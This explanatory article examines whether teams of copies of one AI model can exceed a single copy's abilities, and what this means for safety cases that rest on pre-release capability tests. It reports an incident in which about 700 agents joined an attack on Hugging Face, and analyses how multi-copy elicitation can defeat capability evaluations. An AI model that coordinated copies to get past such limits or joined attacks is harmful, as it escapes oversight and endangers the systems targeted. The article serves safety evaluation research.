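# What many copies of one AI model can do together that one copy cannot

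## What is being claimed about many copies of one model

An AI model such as GPT-4 or Claude consists of a large file of numbers, its weights, and software that uses those numbers to turn input into output. Training produces the file once. A company with enough hardware can then run it many times at once, and each running process is a copy (or instance) of the model. All copies have the same weights, but each has its own context, the instructions, notes and results it works from, so two copies can work on unrelated tasks.

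Before release, developers test a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a company's network. Typically one copy gets a task, some tools and a fixed budget, and the testers see whether it succeeds. After release, the model may run as thousands or millions of copies, and users can point many of them at one problem. Can such a group do what the single copy failed to do, and if so, how much did the single copy's failure show? These questions became urgent in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack that month on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

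Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of making 100 copies of yourself to answer your emails. If a model had 100 emails to answer and each took three minutes, one copy would need five hours. A hundred copies would finish in three minutes of wall-clock (elapsed) time, although their total working time would still be five hours. An agent is a copy that acts through tools over many steps, such as reading the calendar, drafting a reply and sending it. The harness is the software around the model that gives each copy access to the mailbox, sets a spending limit and may let the copies communicate with each other.

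Suppose two people email to ask for the same Tuesday afternoon. Independent copies, which work without communicating, may promise it to both. Copies that can exchange messages or results while they work form a team, and a team can notice the conflict. Often one copy acts as orchestrator, which means it sorts the inbox, assigns the emails and compares the drafts before any are sent. Sorting and comparing also take time, so the three minutes are a best case.

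### The inability argument

Developers have mostly defended the release of a model by arguing that it could not do serious harm even if someone tried to make it do so. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, state the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes arguments that a model is incapable of harm as the core of safety cases up to that time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still gives, as a model claim, that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used".

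Stripped down, the argument has three steps:

1. The model failed the test.
2. The testers drew out the best that the model can do.
3. Nobody will get more out of the model in deployment than the testers did.

If all three hold, the model will not do the dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer version of this argument. A red team (people who play the attacker) designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity. The model must fail these tasks even after extra training aimed at passing them, and it must keep failing them throughout deployment. The red team must also be about as good as real users at finding ways to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues think this could be hard to justify, because a red team will probably not find the best software to put around the model. They therefore propose a margin of safety, where the developer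 shows that the model fails even much easier versions of the task.

The first step still holds even with many copies, because the copy in the test did fail. The claim that the testers drew out the model's best performance is open to question, because a harness that starts 300 copies and lets them talk is another way of drawing it out. Goemans and colleagues already count software of this general kind among the things a thorough tester must try, and a tester who ran only single copies has not tried a harness like this.

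The claim about deployment is open to doubt even if nobody builds a team of copies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a test can miss a failure that later occurs. Users may make different kinds of requests from the testers, or they may make the same kinds of requests far more often. In the second case, the test missed the failure because it was too small, even though it was a fair sample of deployment.

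Work on safety cases has addressed some of this. Clymer and colleagues analyze a "macrosystem", such as OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances, and treat the interactions between its parts as a separate step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists improvements to a system after its release among the open questions. But the bare three-step argument has no step for interactions between copies. It goes from the failure of one copy to the safety of everything the copies might do, so it still needs a reason to think that a group would fail too.

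### Five ways in which copies can add capability

A thousand copies of a model are not necessarily a thousand times as capable as one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the number of copies an inadequate measure of capability because useful work may depend on local information or permissions that extra copies do not bring, and coordination between copies may be unreliable. So anyone who claims that a group can do more than one copy needs to explain how, and there are at least five ways.

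1. More independent attempts. The copies all try the same task without communicating, and one success is enough.
2. Division of labour. An orchestrator splits the task and each copy works on a part small enough for its own context. Epoch AI points out that a single copy spending as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as a whole team would have needed a command of long contexts that the models of 2025 lacked. The gain is large only where the parts need little shared context, and Epoch calls it an open problem how many tasks are like that.
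3. Sharing of results. When one copy finds a dead end or a piece that works, the others need not find it again. They may also all follow the same wrong lead.
4. Speed where there is a deadline.
5. Trials that end the run of the copy that makes them. A copy may test something that will probably crash its own workspace or cost it its task, and leave the result to the others. Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments". A lone copy can make such a trial too, but it will not be around to use what it learned, unless its notes survive and somebody starts another copy to read them. At that point there are two copies.

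### Faster, or otherwise never

Many copies of a model might only do sooner what one copy would do anyway, or they might do something one copy never would. Answering 100 emails in three minutes is the first kind, because one copy would have finished them by the evening. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws a related distinction between mere accumulation and emergent behaviour, which no part of a system shows by itself. Its example is a termite colony, which builds mounds proficiently although a single termite may be unable to build one. In October 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI still treated it as an open question whether teams of AI agents add new capabilities or deliver existing ones faster.

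The claim that one copy could "never" do something needs care, because a copy guessing at random will eventually produce almost anything that can be written down, given unlimited time. A more useful test is to give one copy a hundred times the budget and compare its results with those of a hundred copies. If they match, the group's only advantage was speed. If the single copy's results level off below the group's, because its context is full, it keeps pursuing a bad idea, or it has broken the thing it was working on, then the group added something that a larger budget for one copy would not.

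But speed alone can let a team do what one agent cannot. Suppose an intrusion takes one agent 200 hours and a team of 50 agents eight hours. Perfect sharing of the work would take four hours, so the team wastes half its effort. If the defenders replace the stolen password after a day, the lone agent always fails, but the team may well succeed. A time limit on a test can have the same effect. An agent that fails a ten-hour test might have succeeded with another hour, and a team could have finished within the limit.

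Speed can also increase capability more slowly. Understanding AI gives the example of AI research, where agents that run experiments faster may make the next model cleverer without becoming cleverer themselves.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

More independent attempts are the simplest of the five to analyse. Write p for the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, the chance that every one of them fails is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is whatever remains:

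pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1%. A tester who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of seeing no successes and honestly reporting that the model failed. If somebody then runs 300 copies of the same model, each still with a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the group succeeds with a probability of about 95%.

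The same calculation can be used to work out which values of p a run of failures rules out. After 20 straight failures, p could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose a developer wants to say, with the same confidence, that 300 copies would have at most a 5% chance of even one success. Then p must be below about 0.017%, and showing this takes roughly 17,500 failures in a row. The standard estimator of pass@k, given in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), doesn't help. It takes n attempts, of which c succeeded, and calculates how likely a random choice of k of them is to contain a success. It needs at least k attempts, so 20 attempts give no estimate of pass@300. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst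 the model could do.

The formula holds for one task with its own p, whereas a suite of test tasks yields an average, so the formula does not show that enough copies will do any task. A model with a 1% chance on every task has the same 1% average as a model with a 10% chance on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved if p is 1% on every task | Tasks solved if p is 10% on a tenth of tasks, zero on the rest |
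|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 10% |

The last column never exceeds 10%, however many copies anyone runs. Yet if a tester picks 20 tasks at random and attempts each once, either model has an 82% chance of failing every task. To tell the models apart, the tester has to make many attempts at the same task.

Real suites probably lie between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where many tasks have a tiny but nonzero p. On each task, the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially with k, as the formula requires, but the average over tasks improves much more slowly because some very hard tasks always remain unsolved. The paper also notes that with n attempts per task, a p between zero and 1/n is too small to measure.

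That blind spot matters because a few thousand independent copies will very likely produce at least one success if p is one in a thousand, but none if p is zero. There is reason to expect p to be exactly zero for some tasks, because the copies share their weights, so what one cannot work out, the others cannot either. A team might still complete such a task by dividing it differently or by running trials to discover the missing piece, but the formula does not cover these methods. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula also requires each attempt to be an independent draw. Attempts are no longer independent once copies read each other's notes.

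### Someone or something has to recognise the success

If p is 1%, 300 attempts will contain about three successes and 297 failures. The successes help only if someone can pick one out. Choosing the most common answer won't find one when correct answers are rare, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports many problems where they are.

A program can sometimes check an answer. A proof checker can confirm a formal proof, and a test suite can run a piece of code, though it may pass bad code or reject good code. In other cases, what happens when an answer is tried in the world shows whether it works. Hacking is an awkward case for safety because its successes are so easy to recognise. Testers measure it with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. As Goemans and colleagues remark, the agent either has the flag or it hasn't. A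 real break-in gives a similarly clear signal. But a wrong written recipe for a chemical can look as good as a right one until somebody tries it.

An unreliable checker limits what extra attempts can achieve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) splits the chance of success into the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer and the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts raise only the first factor. Suppose again that p is 1%, and that the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Right and wrong answers are then about equally common among those accepted, so 300 attempts succeed about 50% of the time, compared with 95% with a perfect checker. Making 3,000 attempts does no better. On an easy task, where half the attempts are correct, 99% of the answers accepted by the same checker would be right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*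 (2024) models this mixture of easy and hard tasks, and the hard ones are where people would want extra copies.

When copies check their answers by trying them in the world, one copy's attempt may affect the others'. If 300 copies each try a password on an account that locks after five wrong ones, and the first five are wrong, the other 295 copies can't try theirs.

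## Teams against single agents at equal compute

A useful baseline for a team is what the same number of copies can do without communicating. *Large Language Monkeys* sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Coverage kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. At the time, the best system limited to one attempt solved 43%.

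Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds make 15 calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with many independent attempts. Studies of teams have often compared them with a single attempt instead. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies covering 516 team configurations. In 123 cases, a team had beaten a single attempt and the study also gave a result for several independent attempts. In 53 of those cases, the team did not beat the independent attempts.

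In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), one of the nine, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average. A vote on five agents' opening answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. Two rounds of debate used more compute and lowered the group's accuracy to 71.5%.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

An equal-compute comparison gives the team and the single agent the same total computation, so the team can't win just by using more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tools and prompts stayed the same throughout. Total reasoning steps were capped, so each member of a team got fewer steps than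 an agent working alone.

They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents talk.

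The results, averaged over models, depended heavily on the task:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Relative change across the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
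| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

Across all these results, the average effect of using a team was almost zero (−0.3%). The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each result on them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

The logs show why the finance and crafting results differed so much. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into the grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third assignment was necessary, because the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory. The team used its compute budget on messages about a three-step task in which each step depended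 on the one before.

In a finance task, by contrast, one agent could read the news and regulatory announcements, another could read the company's filings, and a third could examine the effects on its operations. The orchestrator could then combine their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources one at a time and covered them in little depth.

Most of the finance gain did not require the agents to communicate. Independent agents scored about 55%, which is 57% higher than the single agent's score. They gained about 20 percentage points, compared with 28 for the best team, and the orchestrator accounts for the difference.

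### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict when a team would help. The better the single agent was, the less a team added, and beyond a single-agent score of about 45%, extra agents tended to make results worse. They attribute this to coordination adding overhead on any task, while an agent that already succeeds leaves less room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark.

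The 45% threshold is less certain than it looks. It comes from an interaction term between single-agent score and number of agents, which narrowly loses statistical significance after a correction for testing many terms at once. The data also contain exceptions, such as OpenAI's models on the finance tasks, which scored 46.5% alone, just past the threshold, and 79% as centralised teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle in the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

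Saturation offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on the inability argument, because a model that fails nearly all of the dangerous tasks in a test is far below the threshold, where teams have the most room to help. But low scores don't guarantee a gain. Single agents did about equally badly on finance, web research and command-line tasks, and teams helped much only in finance.

### Errors that nobody catches

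Independent agents were the worst kind of team on most of the benchmarks. Independent attempts helped a lot in repeated sampling, but there one correct attempt was enough. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the final step joined the outputs together, including the mistakes, and each agent had only a share of the budget.

The paper reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents.

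The orchestrator's checking still reduced errors in which an agent forgot something it had established earlier. These errors appeared in 8.3% of runs with an orchestrator, compared with 24.1% of runs with independent agents and between 16% and 25% of single-agent runs. However, the 17-fold figure did not by itself predict which teams did badly once the statistical model accounted for efficiency and the other measures. Unchecked errors are a plausible cause of the poor results, but the study doesn't separate their effect from that of splitting the budget.

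### Equal thinking tokens

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead gave single agents and teams the same cap on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning. The cap did not count the prompt or the final answer. Four models, without tools, were tested alone and in five kinds of team on two collections of multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a chain, such as "Who was mayor of the city where the director of this film was born?" The table gives average accuracy for the single agent and two of the teams. In the debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

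| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 500 tokens or more, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Debate performed best at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither arrangement produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. The single agents also used much less of their token allowance than the teams did, so the comparison, if anything, favored the teams.

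The paper explains the result with a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Write Y for the correct answer, C for everything the single agent can see, including its own earlier reasoning, and M for the messages that agents in a team pass on. The messages are made from C, so M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the information that C carries about Y. The best possible predictor working from C therefore makes no more errors than the best one working from M. A single agent that has C can write the team's messages to itself and apply the team's rule for turning them into an answer, so it will do at least as well as the team. It may do better by using something that the messages left out. For example, if one agent reports only that the director was born in Springfield, the next has to guess which Springfield, although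 the first agent's notes may have named the state.

All this assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models lose track of things in long or confusing text, so a team that breaks the problem up may recover information that a single agent overlooks. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context of one model, Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of a team whose members worked in sequence. At 70%, the team was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but the single agent kept its lead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. Irrelevant sentences are closer than random tokens to what agents encounter in practice, so the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that teams help with long, messy tasks.

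A team with a lower average can also solve tasks that the single agent misses. On 1,175 of the harder questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 389 right and the sequential team got 337, including 72 that the single agent had missed. Running both would have given 461 correct answers to someone who could recognise them. A second, varied attempt by a single agent might have found some of those 72, but the paper doesn't test that. Still, the 72 questions matter more than the averages for judging a claim that a model can't do something.

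### Why the two studies differ

One paper reports gains of up to 81% for teams and the other reports almost none, though both report equalising computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that this can mean holding any of six resources equal: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, or calls to tools or checkers. Tran and Kiela controlled thinking tokens. Kim and colleagues capped the number of steps, so token use could still vary.

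They seem to have varied a lot. Kim and colleagues also describe total tokens as equal, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but other figures they report don't fit this. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% and 46.6%), so with equal tokens the two should also have had about the same number of successes per thousand tokens. Instead, they report 21.5 for the teams and 67.7 for the single agents, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

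*PACE* proposes a one-sided rule for such cases. A team's win shows that communication helped only if the baseline had at least as much of the resource as the team. A gain is ruled out if the baseline did at least as well with no more of the resource. By this rule, the PlanCraft losses still count as evidence against a gain, because the teams lost even though they probably spent more. The finance gain is less secure, since a single agent with three times the tokens might have closed some of the gap.

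The tasks differed too. *PACE* proves that if all agents start with the same information and have no outside source, their messages cannot add information about the answer. Talking can still help them use what they have, but so can more attempts or longer reasoning. The multi-hop questions met the proof's conditions, since every agent had the same question and no tools, but the finance agents could each search different documents and bring back facts the others lacked.

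But having different information isn't enough if agents fail to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. All five saw four clues that pointed to the wrong candidate, and each saw two of six additional clues that pointed to the right one. A single copy that saw everything chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five copies that each saw part of the evidence and debated were right 18.2% of the time. Thirty independent votes from copies with partial evidence, using about the same compute, were right only 1% of the time. Both methods did worse than guessing among the four candidates. Every copy mentioned both of its additional clues in only 6% of cases. A stronger model might well share more, but we can't tell how much more from this experiment.

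*PACE* finds that teams score on average 4.2 percentage points below baselines with several attempts or a shared budget. That average is weak evidence about teams in general, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits and the pool includes only 18 results from Kim and colleagues, all from the two software benchmarks. It omits their finance results, where teams gained, and their PlanCraft results, where teams lost.

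### How many agents is a team of thirty?

In the early twentieth century the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a similar law for AI agents, where the loss comes from agents giving the same answers. For N agents, the effective team size is

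N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ = c × N^(−β)

ρ (rho) measures how strongly the answers of two agents agree, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always identical. A team of 30 agents has an effective size of 30 at ρ = 0 and 1 at ρ = 1. The parameter c sets the general level of agreement, and β describes how quickly agreement falls as the team grows. If β is 0, agreement doesn't fall, and the effective size can't exceed 1/c however many agents join. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team size N.

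On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers, the fitted values for agents that debate are c = 0.57 and β ≈ 0, so a team of 30 has an effective size of 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.57), or about 1.7. For agents that answer once without communicating, the fitted values are c = 0.43 and β = 0.25. At N = 30, ρ is then about 0.18 and the effective size is about 4.7.

| Agents | Effective size with debate | Effective size without communication |
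|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 300 (beyond the tested range) | 1.75 | 9.4 |

If the law held at that scale, increasing the number of debating agents from 30 to 300 would add almost nothing. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that values fitted on teams of up to five agents predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12%, so a small trial may show where a larger team's performance would level off.

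The experiments also tested what agents gain from debate. In one control condition, an agent reconsidered its own previous answer, and in another it received answers to unrelated questions. Reconsidering its own answer raised accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points, and the gain from debate was within three points of that. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from reconsidering an answer, which a single agent can do.

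A small effective size isn't necessarily bad, because agents that all give the right answer have an effective size of one, just like agents that all give the same wrong answer. The paper is also inconsistent about independent attempts. It states that they count in full, with ρ equal to zero, but the fit above gives 30 of them an effective size of only 4.7. Both could be true if the attempts are independent once the question is fixed, but often agree because the model has a high probability of giving the same answer each time. The pass@k formula requires only that the attempts be independent for a given question, so an effective size of 4.7 does not mean that 30 attempts have the same chance of a rare success as five. The fits also come mostly from small models answering short questions, not from agents that divide up a long task.

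### Whether equal compute is the right test

A comparison at equal compute is useful to someone deciding whether to spend a fixed budget on a team or a single agent. The inability argument needs a different comparison, because a developer or an attacker may have far more to spend than a tester.

Suppose a tester gives one agent 300,000 tokens and it fails. An attacker then runs 300 agents with 300,000 tokens each, 90 million in all. An equal-compute comparison would give those 300 agents only 1,000 tokens each. They would probably fail, and the tester would learn nothing about the attacker from that result. Kim and colleagues describe a hard limit of three or four agents, beyond which each has too little capacity left to reason well, but that limit applies under a fixed budget. An attacker who buys more tokens with every extra agent still has to spend tokens on coordination, but doesn't have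 to give each agent fewer tokens to reason with.

Tran and Kiela's results show how much the token budget matters. When the budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens, the single agent improved by less than one percentage point, while the ensemble improved by almost nine and nearly caught up. The experiment stops there, so it can't show whether teams would overtake single agents with still more tokens or level off at the same point. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when they can use more tokens. A finding that single agents win at 1,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence about what a team could do with a million.

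Despite this objection, equal-compute studies can help safety testers choose which method to test. An attacker with money can spend it on a debating team, independent attempts or one very long run, and will presumably prefer whatever works best. If independent attempts beat debate at the same cost, as they often did in the studies that *PACE* covers, then a tester who wants to imitate a rich attacker should run independent attempts before building a debating team. To find out whether the chosen method succeeds, the tester still needs a test with a budget closer to the attacker's.

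These results also suggest which dangerous tasks should be tested with a team of agents. Searching thousands of servers for a weak one resembles the finance work, because agents can search separately and report back. Breaking into one server, where each step depends on the last, is more like PlanCraft. The agents in the question-answering experiments could check a partial result only against each other's opinions, a handicap that a hacker's agents would not have.

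## Copies that share checked progress

In some kinds of work a program can measure progress, for example when a game signals that a level is complete or a scorer returns a higher number. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), from UC Berkeley and Microsoft Research, tested whether communication helps in such cases. It is the paper that Understanding AI described as containing one task that only a team could complete.

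Each team is two to five copies of one model, with identical instructions, a shared folder and no orchestrator. Each copy claims a numbered slot in the folder and writes down its approach, which must differ from those in earlier slots. The copies then post measured results and failures to a common log. Under the prompt, a copy should switch to another copy's approach only if that approach has a clearly better measured result or its own is stuck, and even then it should keep at least one difference. The baseline is the best result from the same number of copies working independently, each with the same budget as a team member.

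They used four benchmarks:

- ARC-AGI-3 consists of small grid games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels.
- In polyomino packing, agents write a program that fits up to 10,000 pieces, shaped like those in Tetris, into as small a rectangle as possible. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces cover, averaged over 70 hidden cases.
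- In MNIST compression, agents build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. Its official grader runs only after the agents have stopped.

| Benchmark | Model | Copies per team | Budget per copy | Independent copies | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (games completed) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 5 × the human number of actions | 1.4% | 4.6% |
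| ARC-AGI-3 (games completed) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 5 × the human number of actions | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 hours | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 72 hours | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Packing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 72 hours | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| MNIST (smaller is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 96 hours | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | Varies by task | 62.4% | 60.7% |

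The teams beat the best earlier results, which were 0.894 for packing and 2,461 bytes for MNIST. The MNIST figure comes from an open-source model that Park and colleagues retrained and compressed themselves, so it was easier to beat than a record that many people had tried to improve.

Each packing score is the best from a group of runs, and the groups vary a lot in size. At three hours, the scores compare the best of 60 independent agents with the best of 20 teams. At 72 hours, they compare the best of 12 independent agents with the best of two teams. The MNIST result compares one team with four independent agents. These runs show what a team can reach, but they provide little evidence of how often a team would reach it.

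The logs of the best packing run show the copies building on each other's ideas. The early methods placed each piece as low as possible and stalled at a score near 0.80 because they left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. One copy proposed placing each piece where it touches as many others as possible, but its version was too slow to help. A second copy rebuilt the idea from the message alone, made it fast enough to try every orientation of every piece, and passed 0.90. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box. The strongest independent agent also tried the contact rule but didn't reach the same quality in three hours.

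### The game that only the team finished

On ARC-AGI-3, a team of five agents completed as many games as 33 independent agents would have. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra complete these games easily, so Park and colleagues chose a weaker one to leave room for an effect. No team finished 21 of the 25 games. The team's gain comes from the other four, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from two of those, FT09 and LP85.

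LP85 is the task that Understanding AI mentioned. All 64 independent attempts failed, while the team of five finished it in 65% of 20 trials. The paper's abstract calls this a task that no single agent can solve, but 64 failures can't establish that. At 95% confidence, one agent might still succeed up to 4.6% of the time. At that rate, five independent agents would finish the game in 21% of trials, and matching the team would take 23 agents. So communication helped a great deal even if a single agent's success rate is that high.

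To test whether one agent with a larger budget could match the team, Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of actions, the same total as the whole team had. On LP85, it completed each level in at most 10% of its trials. On another game, SB26, the team finished in 15% of trials, the best of five independent agents finished in about 8%, and the single agent with the larger budget never finished. This is direct evidence that a team can add something other than speed, but it covers only two games, which the researchers picked because teams had done well on them.

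The advantage also depends on how many actions and tokens each agent gets. When five agents split one agent's usual number of actions, the team completed no levels of LP85 after the first and did worse than the single agent. Across all the games, independent agents were ahead of the team until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. The team of five used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but 33 independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many as the team.

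### A model of tasks with stages

Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would need one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while agent B would need four hours for the first and two for the second. Each would take six hours alone. If they share their progress, A finishes the first stage after one hour, both start the second, and B finishes it two hours later. Together they take three hours, because each stage takes only as long as the faster agent needs.

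Park and colleagues extend this to a task with m stages and k agents:

1. An agent finds the next advance at a constant rate r. The chance that it is still searching after t hours is e^(−rt), and its average search takes 1/r hours.
2. If k agents search separately for the same advance, the chance that all of them are still searching is e^(−rt) multiplied by itself k times, or e^(−krt). That is the formula for a single agent with rate kr, so the first success comes after 1/(kr) hours on average.
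3. The successful agent shares the advance and everyone starts on the next stage. All m stages therefore take m/(kr) hours on average.
4. An independent copy has to find all m advances itself, which takes m/r hours on average, and the group has to wait for its luckiest copy.

Suppose a task has ten stages and each agent working alone advances one stage per hour on average. Ten agents that share checked progress finish in an average of one hour, compared with ten hours for a single agent and about 5.7 hours for the fastest of ten independent copies.

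A two-hour deadline makes the gap much wider. At a constant rate, the number of advances in a fixed time follows a Poisson distribution. The team would average 20 advances in two hours and needs ten, so it finishes with a probability of 99.5%. An independent copy averages two advances and reaches ten with a probability of about 0.005%, so the chance that at least one of ten copies does so is about 0.05%. It would take about 114,000 independent copies to match the team's chance of finishing. If the deadline falls between the team's average time and a single agent's, then as tasks get longer (as m grows), the team's chance approaches 100% and the independent copies' chance approaches zero.

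But in this model the team's only advantage is speed. One agent with 20 hours has the same 99.5% chance as the team of ten with two hours each, and ten independent copies reach that chance after about nine hours. So the model doesn't explain LP85, where five times the budget didn't help.

This could happen because agents get stuck. Suppose that at each stage an agent has a 50% chance of settling on a wrong idea, which it gives up only when a teammate posts the right one. A lone agent then gets through ten stages 0.1% of the time, however long it works, and at least one of ten independent copies gets through 1% of the time. A team of ten fails at a stage only if all ten agents get stuck there, which has a 0.1% chance, so it gets through all ten stages 99% of the time. The 50% is hypothetical, but the single agents in the packing experiment did level off at about 0.89, even with 72 hours to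 work.

### What sharing requires

Park and colleagues present their model as an illustration and state its three assumptions: agents can transfer an advance freely, a check confirms each advance, and all agents then start their search afresh. None of these assumptions holds fully in real tasks.

Transferring progress between copies takes time. If a team of ten needs an hour to absorb each advance, it takes 11 hours on average to finish the ten stages, which is longer than one agent takes working alone. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent's winning moves complete the level only in its own session, so each teammate has to replay them.

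Transfer is harder still when improving one part of a solution can spoil another. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) had three agents plan routes for nine robots on a shared grid, with three robots each. When the agents knew nothing about each other's robots, only 2 of 20 runs ended with every robot at its goal and no collisions. When the agents received reports of the collisions found so far, and a coordinator checked each change against the whole plan before accepting it, all 40 runs succeeded. Merging every change without that check was not significantly faster than accepting one checked change per round, and it made the plan worse in about a fifth of rounds. A single agent in charge of all nine robots also found a safe plan in 39 of 40 runs, so using a team improved the routes but did not add a new ability.

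An unreliable check can reverse the advantage of sharing. Suppose that one accepted advance in ten is false and leads everyone who builds on it to a dead end. A team that shares everything has only a 35% chance of avoiding such errors over ten stages. Each independent copy has the same chance, but a false advance stops only the copy that made it. Given enough time, the chance that at least one of ten independent copies completes all ten stages without such an error is almost 99%.

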